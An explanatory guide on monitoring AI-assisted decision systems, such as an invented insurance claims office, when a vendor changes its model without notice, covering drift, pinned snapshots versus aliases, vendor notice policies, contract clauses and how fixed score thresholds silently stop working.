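# Monitoring AI-assisted decision systems when the vendor's model changes without notice

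## AI-assisted decisions, the checks around them, and how those checks go out of date

An AI-assisted decision system is a procedure in which a model's output influences a decision about a person or a case. Insurers use such systems to sort claims, hospitals to rank patients by risk, and banks to assess loan applications. The term applies whether or not a person reviews the output before it takes effect. Often the organisation responsible for the decision pays a vendor for the use of a model it does not own. The vendor runs the model on its own machines and can change it at any time, sometimes without notice.

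An organisation sets its checks on a model according to how the model behaves at the start. When the vendor later changes the model, those checks stay the same even though they were set for different behaviour. Monitoring is supposed to catch this, but people can see a clear shift on a chart and still do nothing.

### What happens to a claim

Take a claims office that receives 10,000 claims a month. The office is an invention, and so are its numbers.

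The input is a claim, which consists of a form, a written account and perhaps some photographs. The office's software sends it to the vendor's *endpoint*, the address through which a customer's software calls the vendor's model. The model returns a score between 0 and 1, with a higher score for a claim that looks more like an invalid one. (In other systems the model returns text, such as a summary of a patient's notes or a draft refusal letter.) The office then applies a *control*, which is any check that limits the harm of a wrong output. Its control is a threshold that sends any claim scoring 0.80 or more to an examiner, a person who reads the file and decides whether to pay. The office pays all other claims straight away. The outcome is a later event that would show whether the decision was right, such as a claimant winning an appeal or an auditor finding a payment that should not have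 been made, but most claims never have one.

OpenAI's moderation endpoint follows the same pattern. It returns a score between 0 and 1 for each of several categories of harmful content, and customers use the scores to filter material or send it to a person for review. Other controls don't use scores. An office might require an examiner to read every claim above a certain sum, and a format check rejects any reply that the customer's software cannot read. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026), a paper on testing applications built on language models, recommends automated checks of this sort, partly because replies can stop following the expected format after a vendor updates its model.

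Of the month's 10,000 claims, 200 are invalid. At first the model and the threshold divide the claims like this:

| | Invalid | Valid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of 0.80 or more: an examiner reviews | 160 | 490 | 650 |
| Score below 0.80: the office pays | 40 | 9,310 | 9,350 |
| All claims | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The threshold catches 160 of the 200 invalid claims (80%) and misses 40. It also sends examiners 490 valid claims, 5% of all the valid ones, so only about a quarter of the claims they review are invalid.

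The score puts the claims in a useful order, but a score of 0.80 does not mean an 80% chance that the claim is invalid. If it did, we would expect at least 520 of the 650 flagged claims to be invalid, and only 160 are. The office found the trade-off between invalid claims caught and claims reviewed acceptable at 0.80, based on how this particular model scored its claims. Under a different model, 0.80 might fall at a very different point in the order.

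Figures like these form part of the office's *validation*, the evidence that a system is fit for its use. An organisation gathers this evidence before it starts using the system and has to gather it again after a change. One row of the table is harder to fill in than the others, because the office's records show that it paid 9,350 claims without review but not that 40 of them were invalid. To estimate that number, the office needs a *random audit*, a full human check of a random sample of cases, including ones that the model passed. Only about one in 234 of the claims paid without review was invalid, so staff are unlikely to find the invalid ones by chance.

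### Three sources of change

The table describes one month and one version of the model. *Drift* is a change over time in a system's inputs, its outputs or the relation between inputs and correct answers. It can come from changes in the world, in the vendor's model or in the people who use the system.

Suppose first that the insurer begins to cover electric bicycles, and the office receives claims of a kind that was rare when it chose its threshold. This is a change in the world. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) describes a similar case, a business that makes predictions from socio-economic factors while the make-up of its customer base shifts. Statisticians write X for the inputs and y for the correct answer. The bicycles change P(X), the mix of inputs, which *Frouros* (2022), a paper presenting a software library for detecting drift, calls data drift. Concept drift is a change in P(y|X),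 the probability of an answer given the input. It would occur if fraudsters learned to write claims the way honest people do, so that a type of claim that was nearly always sound last year is now rather more likely to be invalid.

The terminology is not settled. Data drift is also called covariate shift or virtual concept drift. Medical papers such as *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts* use the term dataset shift for any difference in the joint distribution of inputs and answers between the data used to build a model and the data it receives later. Changes also differ in speed, which affects how easily they are noticed. *CaDrift* (2026), which presents a generator of artificial drifting data, distinguishes an abrupt change, which is complete in a single step, from a gradual one, in which old and new patterns both appear for a while, and an incremental one, in which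 everything moves slightly at every step. Old patterns can also return, as seasonal ones do. An abrupt change is easy to spot on a monthly chart, but an incremental one can become large before any single month looks odd.

A vendor's update can change the rule that turns an input into a score while the data stay the same. For example, a claim for a cracked windscreen scores 0.83 on Monday, but after an update an identical claim scores 0.76 on Tuesday and the office pays it unread. P(X) and P(y|X) are unchanged. The statistical definitions of data drift and concept drift describe changes in the data, so they don't cover this case, and a detector that monitors only the inputs will miss it. A better instrument is a *golden set*, a fixed collection of cases with agreed correct answers, which the office reruns to see whether the model's behaviour has changed. Since the cases stay the same, any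 shift in the scores beyond the ordinary variation between runs has to come from the vendor's side.

A *silent update* is a change that the vendor did not tell its users about before it took effect. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) uses the term slightly differently, for a change that materially affects what users experience without corresponding public disclosure. A claims office needs the stricter test of advance notice, because if an announcement comes a week late, the office has already paid a week's claims based on the new scores.

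A vendor can change more than the weights, the learned numbers inside the model. Abraham and Bucknall also include changes to the system around the model: the standing instructions that a vendor adds to each request, the safety classifiers, and the rules that route a request to one model or another. They treat an undisclosed change to a classifier as a silent update even if the weights stay the same. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), who take the customer's side in *Test Before You Deploy*, use the term behavioural drift for unintended changes that can violate an application's requirements. They stress that such changes can occur while the endpoint stays the same.

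The name a customer uses to call a model affects whether the vendor can switch versions without notice. A *snapshot* is a dated model version that the vendor offers under a fixed identifier. An *alias* is a model name that the vendor can point to a different version at any time. When OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 family, for instance, its *Changelog* listed gpt-5.6 as an alias that routes requests to the model gpt-5.6-sol. *LLM Code Smells* (2026), a catalogue of recurring faults in software that calls language models, includes reliance on an alias because the system's behaviour may change although nobody has touched its code. It proposes specifying a snapshot and recording the identifier with every run, but the classifiers and routing rules around the model can still change. Setting the model's randomness to zero doesn't help much either. Abraham and Bucknall point out that this can steady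 the answers of one snapshot but doesn't guarantee that the same snapshot will still be available later.

The third source is the people. An examiner who has found three flagged claims in every four to be sound may, by the sixth month, read them faster and question less. The review is then a weaker check, even though the scores and the threshold haven't changed. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy, Singh and colleagues, 2021), a letter to a medical journal, divides the causes of such problems into changes in technology, in population and setting, and in behaviour. The behavioural causes include changes that the system itself brings about, such as clinicians coming to rely on it too much, as well as new incentives that alter what staff write down. In the claims office, call handlers might learn which phrases tend to send a claim to review and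 leave them out, which would change the system's inputs.

These sources of change can occur together, and different ones can produce the same line on a chart. If fewer claims reach the examiners this month, invalid claims may have become rarer, the model may be giving lower scores, or the call handlers may have changed their wording. It is worth finding the cause because different causes need different remedies. A lower score for the same claim calls for a new threshold or a conversation with the vendor, but neither would help if an examiner were making mistakes because of fatigue.

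### How a check stops working

The first failure occurs when a control stays fixed while the behaviour it was tuned to changes. Engineers described it well before the current generation of language models. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google observe that people often set decision thresholds by hand, and that an old threshold may be invalid after the model updates on new data. This can happen even when the vendor improves the model. In another of their examples, a model has adapted to the error in a badly calibrated input signal, so a silent update that corrects the signal disrupts the model. The same could happen at the claims office. Its scores overstate the chance that a claim is invalid, and if the vendor corrected them, most of the 650 flagged claims would drop below 0.80 and the office would pay them without anyone reading them.

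Vendors sometimes warn customers that their models will change. OpenAI, for example, tells users of its moderation endpoint that it plans to upgrade the underlying model continuously, so custom policies that rely on the scores may need recalibration over time. Because this warning is general, customers still have to find out when an upgrade has happened and how much it has changed the scores.

This failure is hard to notice because it doesn't cause an error. When a reply arrives in the wrong format, the software stops or logs an error, and somebody has to fix it. But when a claim that used to score 0.83 scores 0.76, the software still receives a valid number. The score is now below the 0.80 threshold, so the office pays the claim. The examiners may notice that they had fewer claims to review that week.

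The second failure is *drift blindness*, in which an organisation's monitoring runs but either does not reveal drift that matters or does not lead anyone to act on it. If an office's charts track response times, the number of claims processed and the length of the examiners' queue, but not missed claims, they can all look healthy while the number of missed claims climbs. Even when the charts do show a change, nobody may act on it. An analyst may notice that the count of flagged claims has fallen and mention it in a meeting, where everyone assumes that it is somebody else's job to decide whether it means anything.

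Chishti and colleagues write that "detection alone is not governance". Someone still has to decide which changes matter for the application, how much deviation is tolerable and what should happen beyond that limit. Sculley and colleagues likewise pair live monitoring with a response, automated where possible, because people may not answer alerts reliably when time is short. A participant in the workshops behind *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) said it was unclear what the plan is once an anomaly turns up.

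Two arrangements fill that gap. *Escalation* means passing a warning, within a set time, to someone with authority to restrict or stop the system. A *fallback* is how an organisation makes its decisions while the model is restricted or withdrawn. A fallback needs some thought in advance. If the claims office switched the model off and had its examiners read everything, they would have 10,000 files a month to read instead of 650, more than fifteen times the work. A manager with no other fallback will be slow to act on even a clear warning.

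The two failures make each other worse. A threshold that no longer fits keeps causing harm until someone notices and acts, so the harm from a silent update depends heavily on what the customer does afterward.

### The order of work

An organisation in the claims office's position does best to start by finding out what the vendor can change and what notice it must give. The next step is to list every control that depends on the model's earlier behaviour, with the 0.80 threshold near the top. The list shows what a change test has to protect. The office can then build its golden set and rerun it to learn whether the model has changed. A stable model can still produce bad decisions if circumstances or the examiners have changed, so the office also has to monitor the decisions themselves, including those whose correct answers become known late or never.

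The office then assigns each signal on the dashboard to a named person, with an action to take, and schedules reviews, deciding what each must do. It also decides who can stop the model, what replaces it, and how to fix decisions that went wrong before anyone noticed. The strength of the evidence for each measure is best considered once the measures themselves are clear.

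## Find out what the vendor can change, and what notice you are owed

The claims office's software calls the vendor's model by name. An unchanged name is only a partial guarantee that the model is unchanged, even when the name refers to a dated snapshot, but staff are likely to treat it as a full one. A claim's score depends on the model's weights, the version the name points to, any instructions the vendor adds, the safety filters, the default settings, and the software and hardware that run the model. The vendor can change most of these without changing the name.

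### What a snapshot holds still

A snapshot protects the model's weights best. OpenAI says snapshots let customers lock in a version so that its performance and behaviour remain consistent. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, the company does not update the weights or configuration of an existing model ID (the name a customer puts in a request) and gives any updated version a new ID.

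An alias gives no such protection. Aliases and snapshots can look alike, and a developer who has learned one vendor's naming convention can easily misread another's. Anthropic stopped putting dates in its model IDs with the Claude 4.6 generation, so claude-sonnet-4-6 is a snapshot, while claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the latest dated snapshot of that version. At OpenAI, gpt-5.5 is an alias and gpt-5.5-2026-04-23 is the snapshot.

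Some aliases move often. OpenAI repointed chat-latest, which follows the model in ChatGPT, on 24 June, 6 August, 7 October and 24 November 2026, though it recommends other models for production use. Anthropic's older aliases moved more predictably. The September 2025 edition of its *Models overview* said that aliases typically moved to a new snapshot within a week of the snapshot's release.

A customer who calls a model through an endpoint normally writes its own standing instructions, known as the *system prompt*, and can keep them in its own code, where the vendor will not edit them. (OpenAI has also stored prompts for customers, but it scheduled that service to close on 30 November 2026.) It is less clear whether a vendor can change the instructions that it adds itself. Anthropic has promised not to alter a model's "configuration", which may include these instructions, but it does not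 define the word, so a customer who depends on this should ask.

Even if you use a fixed snapshot of a model, the vendor can still change the safety filters and the routing. Anthropic confirms this for its own models and says the sampling logic (the step that picks each word from the model's probabilities) can change too. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI introduced monitoring of agent work that can stop a conversation for review. In a claims office, a stricter filter might be triggered by a claimant's account of an assault and return a refusal instead of a score. Routing could also send a request to a different model. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) raises the possibility that a provider switches to a lighter model at peak times or chooses a variant according to the query.

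A vendor can change default settings when it releases a new model or on an existing service. OpenAI says the default reasoning effort, which controls how much work a model does on a problem before it answers, was medium in GPT-5, none in GPT-5.1 and medium again in GPT-5.5. A customer who stayed on a snapshot would not have been affected by those changes. But on 29 May 2026 OpenAI changed a default on existing services, extending the storage of cached prompts to 24 hours for organisations that had not arranged for zero data retention. This should not alter any score, but an office that sends claimants' medical details would want to know about it.

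Writing every setting into the request helps, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will use those settings. In January 2026 OpenAI fixed a fault that had made one of its image models use high fidelity for edits even when customers had explicitly asked for low.

It is less clear whether a vendor can change the model's numerical precision. Storing the weights with fewer digits (quantisation) makes a model cheaper to run, at the risk of slightly different answers. Chauvin and colleagues suggest that some providers might do this without telling customers, but they don't show that any particular vendor has. A promise of fixed weights seems to rule it out, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic mentions precision in its statement about snapshots, so a customer could reasonably ask for a sentence on it.

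The vendor can change the serving software and hardware even when you use a fixed model snapshot. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) lists the choice of graphics processor, the version of the software that drives it and the compiler's optimisations among the things that can affect outputs. In February 2026 OpenAI made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster by reworking how it serves the model, and told customers that the weights had not changed. Anthropic says that infrastructure updates occasionally produce minor differences in behaviour, and that these updates are the most likely cause when a previously stable model ID starts to behave unexpectedly.

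Whether a minor difference matters depends on the control. Someone reading a model's summary of a file may never notice the difference, but it can push a claim that scores close to 0.80 across the threshold.

### What notice the vendors give

Vendors' notice periods mostly cover retirement, after which requests to a model fail. OpenAI's minimum notice period depends on the kind of model. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* sets a single minimum for publicly released models and lists the earliest date each active model could retire. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, also sets an earliest retirement date when a model launches.

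| Vendor and date of terms | Minimum notice before retirement | Other dates and exceptions | What happened in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, November 2026 | 6 months for generally available models; 3 months for specialised variants and image models | Previews may get only about 2 weeks; safety or compliance concerns can shorten any period | 3 months for GPT-4.1, announced on 14 October |
| Anthropic, October 2026 | 60 days for publicly released models | Each active model has a "not sooner than" date | 61 days for Claude Sonnet 4.5, announced on 30 September |
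| Microsoft Azure, April 2026 | 60 days for generally available models | Retirement no sooner than 365 days after launch; 90 to 120 days for previews | Automatic upgrades of some GPT-4o deployments from 9 March |

The last column shows why a customer should compare policy with practice. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-4.1 and the remaining GPT-4o snapshots would shut down on 14 January 2027. Its policy for generally available models promises six months' notice, but it gave three, and it gave no reason in its deprecation notice. Anthropic has kept to its minimum, but narrowly. Its four retirement notices with dates in 2026 gave 60 to 62 days, whereas customers of Claude Opus 3 had about six months in 2025. An office should plan for the minimum notice.

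Automatic upgrades can replace a model before its retirement date. According to the third-party tracker *OpenAI API Changes & Updates*, Microsoft scheduled standard deployments of GPT-4o to retire on 31 March 2026, with automatic upgrades starting on 9 March. A customer who had planned only for the retirement date might have had a different model making its decisions up to 22 days earlier than expected.

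None of these periods applies to a change in a filter, a compiler or a router. Customers usually learn about such changes, if at all, from a changelog. In its March 2025 API reference, OpenAI classed changes in how a model responds to prompts between snapshots as backwards-compatible. That definition makes sense to an engineer whose software still runs, but the office's threshold depends on the behaviour it leaves out. OpenAI also advised customers in the reference to pin a version and run their own evaluations.

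The policies also change. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Deprecations* included a promise to give as much notice as reasonably possible when safety or compliance forced an early retirement. By November, OpenAI had removed that sentence but kept the exception for early retirements. A customer who relies on a published policy should save a dated copy.

Retirement dates and notice periods also depend on who sells you the model. Anthropic warns that Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud set their own retirement dates for the Claude models they offer. Snowflake announced in *Cortex model deprecations for May 2026* that calls to Claude Opus 4 on its data platform would fail after 1 May, about six weeks before Anthropic retired the model on 15 June. *OpenAI API Changes & Updates* gives 14 October 2026 as Azure's retirement date for GPT-4.1, three months before OpenAI's own. DigitalOcean, a cloud company that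 resells access to models, emails customers 14 days before retirement but may adjust that period for models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

Fourteen days is a short time to show that a replacement model works. Suppose the office runs the old and new models side by side on every incoming claim, and 200 invalid claims arrive each month. It would see about 93 invalid claims in 14 days, 400 in 60 days and 1,200 in six months. If the new model's true catch rate is 80%, the measured rate would have a 95% margin of error of about 8 percentage points after 14 days, 4 after 60 days and 2 after six months. These figures are optimistic because they assume that someone identifies every invalid claim, including those that both models pass. Testing the new model on stored claims with agreed answers can make up part of the shortfall.

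### Changes that reached customers

In August and September 2025, bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded Claude's answers. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, citing Anthropic's explanation, report that the bugs affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak and went undetected for weeks. The causes included routing errors that sent requests to misconfigured servers. Using a fixed snapshot of the model did not protect customers, because the bugs were outside the model's weights.

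A partial fault like this is hard for the customer to notice. At a rate of 16%, the claims office would get about five good answers for every bad one, and a staff member who resubmitted a puzzling claim would probably see a normal score the second time. After the vendor repairs the servers, the office still needs to know which past claims the faulty servers processed, and it can't tell from the model name.

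xAI's troubles in 2025 came from the system prompt. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues count three incidents in which users of X, the social network, received answers from a version of its Grok model with an altered prompt. xAI's staff attributed two of them to rogue employees and one to a bad update. After the incident in May, the company said that an unauthorised change had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. These incidents concerned a chatbot on a social network, and they don't show that xAI altered what customers received through its endpoints. They do show that an individual inside a vendor can change a model's behaviour without going through the vendor's own review. Many suppliers of claims or medical software build a product by putting their own prompt around somebody else's model, and their customers run the same risk.

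Two later cases at OpenAI are more relevant to a claims office, because claims come with photographs. On 13 March 2026, OpenAI corrected a small bug in how GPT-5.4 processed images. It told customers that some uses might improve and that they did not need to do anything. On 25 September, it fixed a more serious bug that had degraded image understanding in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, two models it had released three days earlier, and advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations.

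The September advice is the better of the two for anyone who uses a threshold, because an improvement can disrupt a control as easily as a fault can. If an office had validated GPT-6 Sol between 22 and 25 September, its evidence would have been about a version that no longer existed, and the model's name would not have shown the change.

OpenAI published both fixes, but other providers have disclosed less. When Chauvin and colleagues saw signs of change on several companies' endpoints in 2025, they asked some of the providers to confirm and explain the changes. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply, while Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details. Nebius AI added that it regularly makes changes.

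*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4, and people often cite it as proof that models get worse without warning. In the paper's first edition, GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that every number in that test was prime. The March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version "not prime", so the result showed a change in the model's usual answer and no loss of mathematical ability. Chauvin and colleagues add that the two versions were explicitly different, so the study did not catch a vendor changing a model behind a fixed name.

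Both objections are sound, and the study is now old. But a change in a model's behavior is enough to break a control, even if its ability stays the same. Chen, Zaharia and Zou also found that the share of GPT-4's programs that ran as delivered fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version added formatting marks around the code. The code may have been as good as before, but a customer whose software ran the replies unedited would have seen most of them fail.

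### Agreeing on changes in advance

Medical regulation offers a better model. A manufacturer of software that detects fractures on X-rays, for example, normally needs a new review by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a significant change. Under a *predetermined change control plan*, the manufacturer describes its intended changes in the original application. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each one.

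Under the FDA's December 2024 guidance, such a plan should have three parts. The first describes the specific modifications the manufacturer intends to make. The second is a protocol covering the data it will use, how it will test each modification, the results each modification must achieve, and how it will release the update and inform users. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, including their combined effect. A change outside the plan generally requires a new submission to the FDA. The guidance also recommends that the labelling state that the device has such a plan, and that the manufacturer revise the labelling when it makes a change so that users can learn what is different.

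The claims office can borrow this structure, but its position differs in two ways. A manufacturer has to answer to the FDA, while the office has only its contract to hold the vendor to account. The maker of a fracture detector also knows what the product is for and can test it for that use. The vendor of a general model doesn't know that one customer pays every claim scored below 0.80, so it can't decide whether an update is safe for that customer. The office therefore has to set the pass mark, and could require a new version to send examiners at least 160 of every 200 invalid claims without raising their workload above 650 claims a month.

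### The inventory entry and the contract

The office needs a record of which models it uses before it can negotiate anything. Compiling one can be hard in a large organisation, where several teams may call models from old scripts. Anthropic helps by letting customers export their usage by model and by API key (the credential that identifies a calling program). If OpenAI has set a shutdown date for a model, a customer's software can look it up automatically.

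An entry for the claims model might read as follows. The vendor and the model name are as fictional as the office.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision affected | Whether an examiner reads a claim or the office pays it unread; 10,000 claims a month |
| Name in the code | claims-triage, an alias; move to a dated snapshot at the next validation |
| Supply chain | Bought directly from a claims-software vendor; ask whose model lies underneath and where it runs |
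| Settings | Reasoning effort and image detail written into every request; system prompt kept in the office's own code |
| Known dependent control | Review threshold of 0.80 |
| Evidence | Date of the last validation, the version tested and where the results are |
| Retirement | Earliest date, recommended replacement, and any automatic upgrade before that date |
| Notices | Shared mailbox, with a named person and a deputy who read it |
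| Terms | Dated copies of the contract and of the vendor's published policy |

The mailbox line matters because OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft all notify affected customers of model retirements, but a message to the developer who opened the account three years ago may reach nobody. The supply-chain line matters because a software vendor that builds on another company's model may get only 60 days' notice itself, so it can't safely promise its customers 90 days unless it has already tested a successor.

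The contract can then deal with the gaps in the vendors' standard policies. For the claims office, five clauses would do most of the work:

- **Advance notice of changes.** The vendor tells the office at least 30 days before it changes the weights, its own instructions, the filters, the routing, the defaults or the number precision in a way that could affect scores. Urgent security fixes may come first, with notice the same day.
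- **A period of overlap.** The old and new versions remain available together for at least 60 days, and no automatic upgrade takes place during that time without the office's consent.
- **A version record.** Every response carries an identifier for the model and for the serving configuration, which the office stores with the claim.
- **Notice of faults.** If the vendor discovers that a fault has affected outputs, it gives the office the dates and a list of the affected requests within a fixed time.
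- **The same terms down the chain.** A vendor that relies on another company's model passes on that company's notices within one working day.

The numbers are negotiable, and the 60 days of overlap come from the margins of error worked out above. The fault clause covers problems like the one Anthropic had in 2025, when a customer would have needed to identify which of its requests were affected in order to correct the decisions. The clause works only if the vendor keeps suitable logs, so the office should ask about them before it signs. The first clause may be the hardest to get, because a vendor that adjusts its servers every week won't want to announce each adjustment. An office that received fifty notices a year would also soon stop reading them. A fair compromise is for the vendor to run an agreed set of test claims before and after each change, and to give notice when more than a stated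 share of them cross 0.80 in either direction.

A small customer with an ordinary online account can rarely negotiate any of this. It has only the published policy, which the vendor can revise. It can still pin a version, save the terms and run its own tests. If the decisions are serious enough, the lack of a contractual promise is a reason to buy elsewhere.

### The case against pinning

Pinning a snapshot has drawbacks, some of which appear only later. The customer misses improvements in the weights, including corrections to faults that affect its own cases. Anthropic releases every change of weights under a new ID, so a customer who keeps the old ID gets none of these changes. Pinned customers still receive repairs to the surrounding software, as they did with OpenAI's image fixes, so they bear some of the risk of change while missing part of the benefit.

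Pinning also only postpones migration. When OpenAI moved the aliases of two small audio models to newer versions in January 2026, it told customers which older snapshots to use if they didn't want to switch. According to OpenAI, it shut those snapshots down on 23 July, so pinning delayed the migration by about six months.

The eventual move to a new model can be a large change. A customer who pinned GPT-5 at its release in August 2025 had until 11 December 2026 to switch models. By then OpenAI had released GPT-5.1, 5.2, 5.4, 5.5 and 5.6 as well as several GPT-6 models, and the customer faced the accumulated differences all at once. OpenAI also changed its recommended replacement during the notice period, from gpt-5.6-sol in August to gpt-6.1-sol by November, so an office that had begun testing promptly had to decide whether to start again.

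Some differences between model versions show up at the first request. Suppose an office uses Claude Sonnet 4.5 and sets *temperature*, which controls the randomness of the answers, to zero. The recommended successor, Claude Sonnet 5.5, returns an error for any temperature other than the default. The office will see the error immediately and can fix it in an afternoon. A shift in the scores produces no error, and the office may have to look for it under a deadline that someone else has set. After that deadline, the office can't go back to the old version if the new one is unsatisfactory.

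Pinning is still the better choice for a system that pays or refuses claims. An alias exposes the office to the same differences in smaller steps, but on dates that the office doesn't control and may not hear about. The office shouldn't pin a version and then forget about it. It can test each likely successor when the vendor releases it, while the old model will still be available for months, and switch on a date it chooses. This takes staff time and means paying for two models for a while. A team that uses a model only to draft internal notes, which someone reads before anyone acts on them, could reasonably follow the alias and use the time for other work.

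## List the controls that depend on the model's earlier behaviour

The inventory entry for the claims model lists one dependent control, the review threshold of 0.80, but the office has four more. The office prompts the model to give its score in a set format, and a short program called a *parser* extracts the number from the reply. A filter finds claims with handwritten receipts, which the model tends to score too low, and adds 0.10 to their scores before the office applies the threshold. The examiners can review 650 files a month, so when more claims than that reach 0.80, they start with the highest scores. They have also learned where the model is usually wrong, and read some flagged claims more closely as a result.

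Whoever chose the threshold probably wrote down why. The filter may be recorded only in a few lines of code that a former colleague added after a bad month, and the examiners' habits are not written down anywhere. All five controls depend on how the old model behaved, but they fail in different ways, and fixing one can leave another broken.

### The threshold

Let s be the score that the old model gives a claim and t the threshold, so that the office reviews the claim when s ≥ t. Suppose that after an update the same claim scores g(s), where g is a strictly increasing function. That means the order of the claims is unchanged: if one claim used to score higher than another, it still does. Nobody has touched t, so the office now reviews a claim when

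g(s) ≥ t, which is the same as s ≥ g⁻¹(t).

The function g⁻¹ converts a new score back into the old one. Leaving the threshold at t therefore has the same effect as moving it to g⁻¹(t) on the old scale. If the update lowers scores, g⁻¹(t) is higher than t and fewer claims reach an examiner.

For example, let g(s) = s^1.5, which lowers every score between 0 and 1. A windscreen claim that scored 0.83 on Monday then scores 0.76 on Tuesday. A new score of 0.80 corresponds to an old score of about 0.86, so the office has in effect raised its threshold by 0.06 without anyone deciding to. Setting the threshold at g(t), which is 0.80^1.5, or about 0.716, corrects this. Since g(s) ≥ g(t) exactly when s ≥ t, the office again reviews the same claims.

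The office can adjust its threshold without knowing the formula for g. If both versions are available, it can score the same batch of claims with each and find the new score that matches an old 0.80. If the old version is gone, it can lower the threshold until it flags 6.5% of claims again. This second method relies on the mix of incoming claims having stayed the same and the update having kept the claims in the same order by score.

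If the new model ranks claims in a different order, resetting the threshold may not restore the old division. Suppose an invalid claim used to score 0.85 and a valid one 0.70, and they now score 0.65 and 0.75. Any threshold low enough to send the invalid claim to an examiner now sends the valid one too. This matters only when claims on opposite sides of the old threshold change order. Two claims that scored 0.90 and 0.95 can change order and both still go to an examiner. Resetting the threshold may also fail if the new model gives only round scores, such as 0.70 and 0.75, because claims that used to fall on opposite sides of the threshold may now share a score.

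A model that ranks claims differently isn't necessarily worse, and the office may find a threshold that catches more invalid claims for the same work. But that threshold would be a new control for a new model, so it would need fresh validation.

### The claims office after an update

Here are the office's figures for a month before the update and a month after. Each month had 10,000 claims, of which 200 were invalid.

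| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid claims flagged | 160 | 100 |
| Valid claims flagged | 490 | 196 |
| Total reviews | 650 | 296 |
| Share of flags that are right | 24.6% | 33.8% |
| Invalid claims paid unread | 40 | 100 |

The office now pays 100 invalid claims a month, up from 40, but without a random audit it can't see this figure, which is in the last row of the table. The other figures appear to show an improvement. Examiners have less than half as much to read, and a third of the claims they read turn out to be invalid, up from a quarter. Fewer honest claimants have to wait.

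Overall accuracy would mislead the office as well. If we count a decision as right when the office flags an invalid claim or pays a valid one, accuracy rises from 94.7% to 97.0%. But an office that flagged nothing would score 98%, because only 2% of claims are invalid. With so few invalid claims, accuracy mostly measures how rarely the office flags a valid one.

If the update kept the claims in the same order, all the lost flags come from claims that used to score between 0.80 and 0.86. There are 354 of these claims and 60 are invalid, so examiners would have to read about six files to find each invalid one. A manager might decide to raise the threshold to avoid that reading, but here nobody made the decision. Lowering the threshold to 0.716 would bring back the original 160 invalid and 490 valid claims. If the office lowers it until 650 claims are flagged and finds only 130 invalid ones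 among them, the ranking has probably changed.

### Two thresholds that failed in breast screening

Breast screening provides a measured example, although the X-ray equipment changed and the AI model stayed the same. Researchers ran a commercial AI reader on 55,916 screening examinations from Grampian, Scotland, between 2016 and 2019. The model scores each examination from 0 to 1, and a score at or above the threshold means the woman is recalled for more tests. At the vendor's preset threshold, the model would have recalled 47.7% of the women, while the screening service had actually recalled 5.0%.

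After the vendor worked out a threshold for the site, a second problem appeared. The model's recall rate jumped at a different date on each of four mammography machines, and the dates matched an upgrade of the machines' own software. The monthly rate was between 8.3% and 13.2% before the upgrade and between 23.8% and 38.6% afterwards. The first human reader's rates barely changed, so whatever the upgrade did to the images affected the model much more than it affected people.

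The vendor responded by setting a separate threshold for each software version, 0.2712 before the upgrade and 0.4319 after it. On the examinations not used to set them, the two thresholds lowered the recall rate from 48.3% to 13.0%. However, the model now caught 277 of the 303 cancers that screening had found, down from 298 with the preset threshold. The vendor also needed 35 extra cancer cases to set the later threshold, because too few had accumulated since the upgrade. The claims office, with only 200 invalid claims a month, would face the same shortage.

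In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) describe a similar problem. They ran Google's mammography model at two London screening services without letting it influence care, and had set the initial thresholds using historical data. After about two weeks, the model was recalling 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human reader recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. They adjusted the thresholds, and the model's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%.

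They also reported the AUC, which measures how well a model ranks cancers above healthy cases and equals 1 for a perfect ranking. It was 0.98 in both the older and the new data. The ranking seems to have held while the threshold failed, which is close to the situation that g describes. The evidence is a little weak, because the new data contained only 73 cancers and two models with the same AUC can still order individual cases differently. Kelly and colleagues attribute the change to a shift in the data between 2016 and 2023, so this isn't an example of a vendor's update either.

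In both cases the model flagged too much. Clinics that had to recall twice as many women as usual would soon complain. The claims office has a harder problem because its workload fell.

### Right before, wrong after

A *negative flip* is a case that the old version of a model gets right and the new version gets wrong. A positive flip is the reverse. Suppose an update raises accuracy from 90% to 93% on 1,000 test cases:

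| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 860 | 40 | 900 |
| Old version wrong | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Total | 930 | 70 | 1,000 |

The new version is more accurate, yet 4% of cases are negative flips, and 40 of its 70 mistakes are ones that the old version did not make. This can't be seen from the two accuracy figures, because they give only the difference between positive and negative flips, here 7% minus 4%. The same three-point rise could come from 3% positive and no negative flips, or from 10% positive and 7% negative.

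Customers build their controls around the old mistakes, so the 40 new mistakes are the most likely to get past them. If the claims stayed in the same order, the update at the claims office produced 294 positive flips and 60 negative ones, all of them invalid claims that the office paid.

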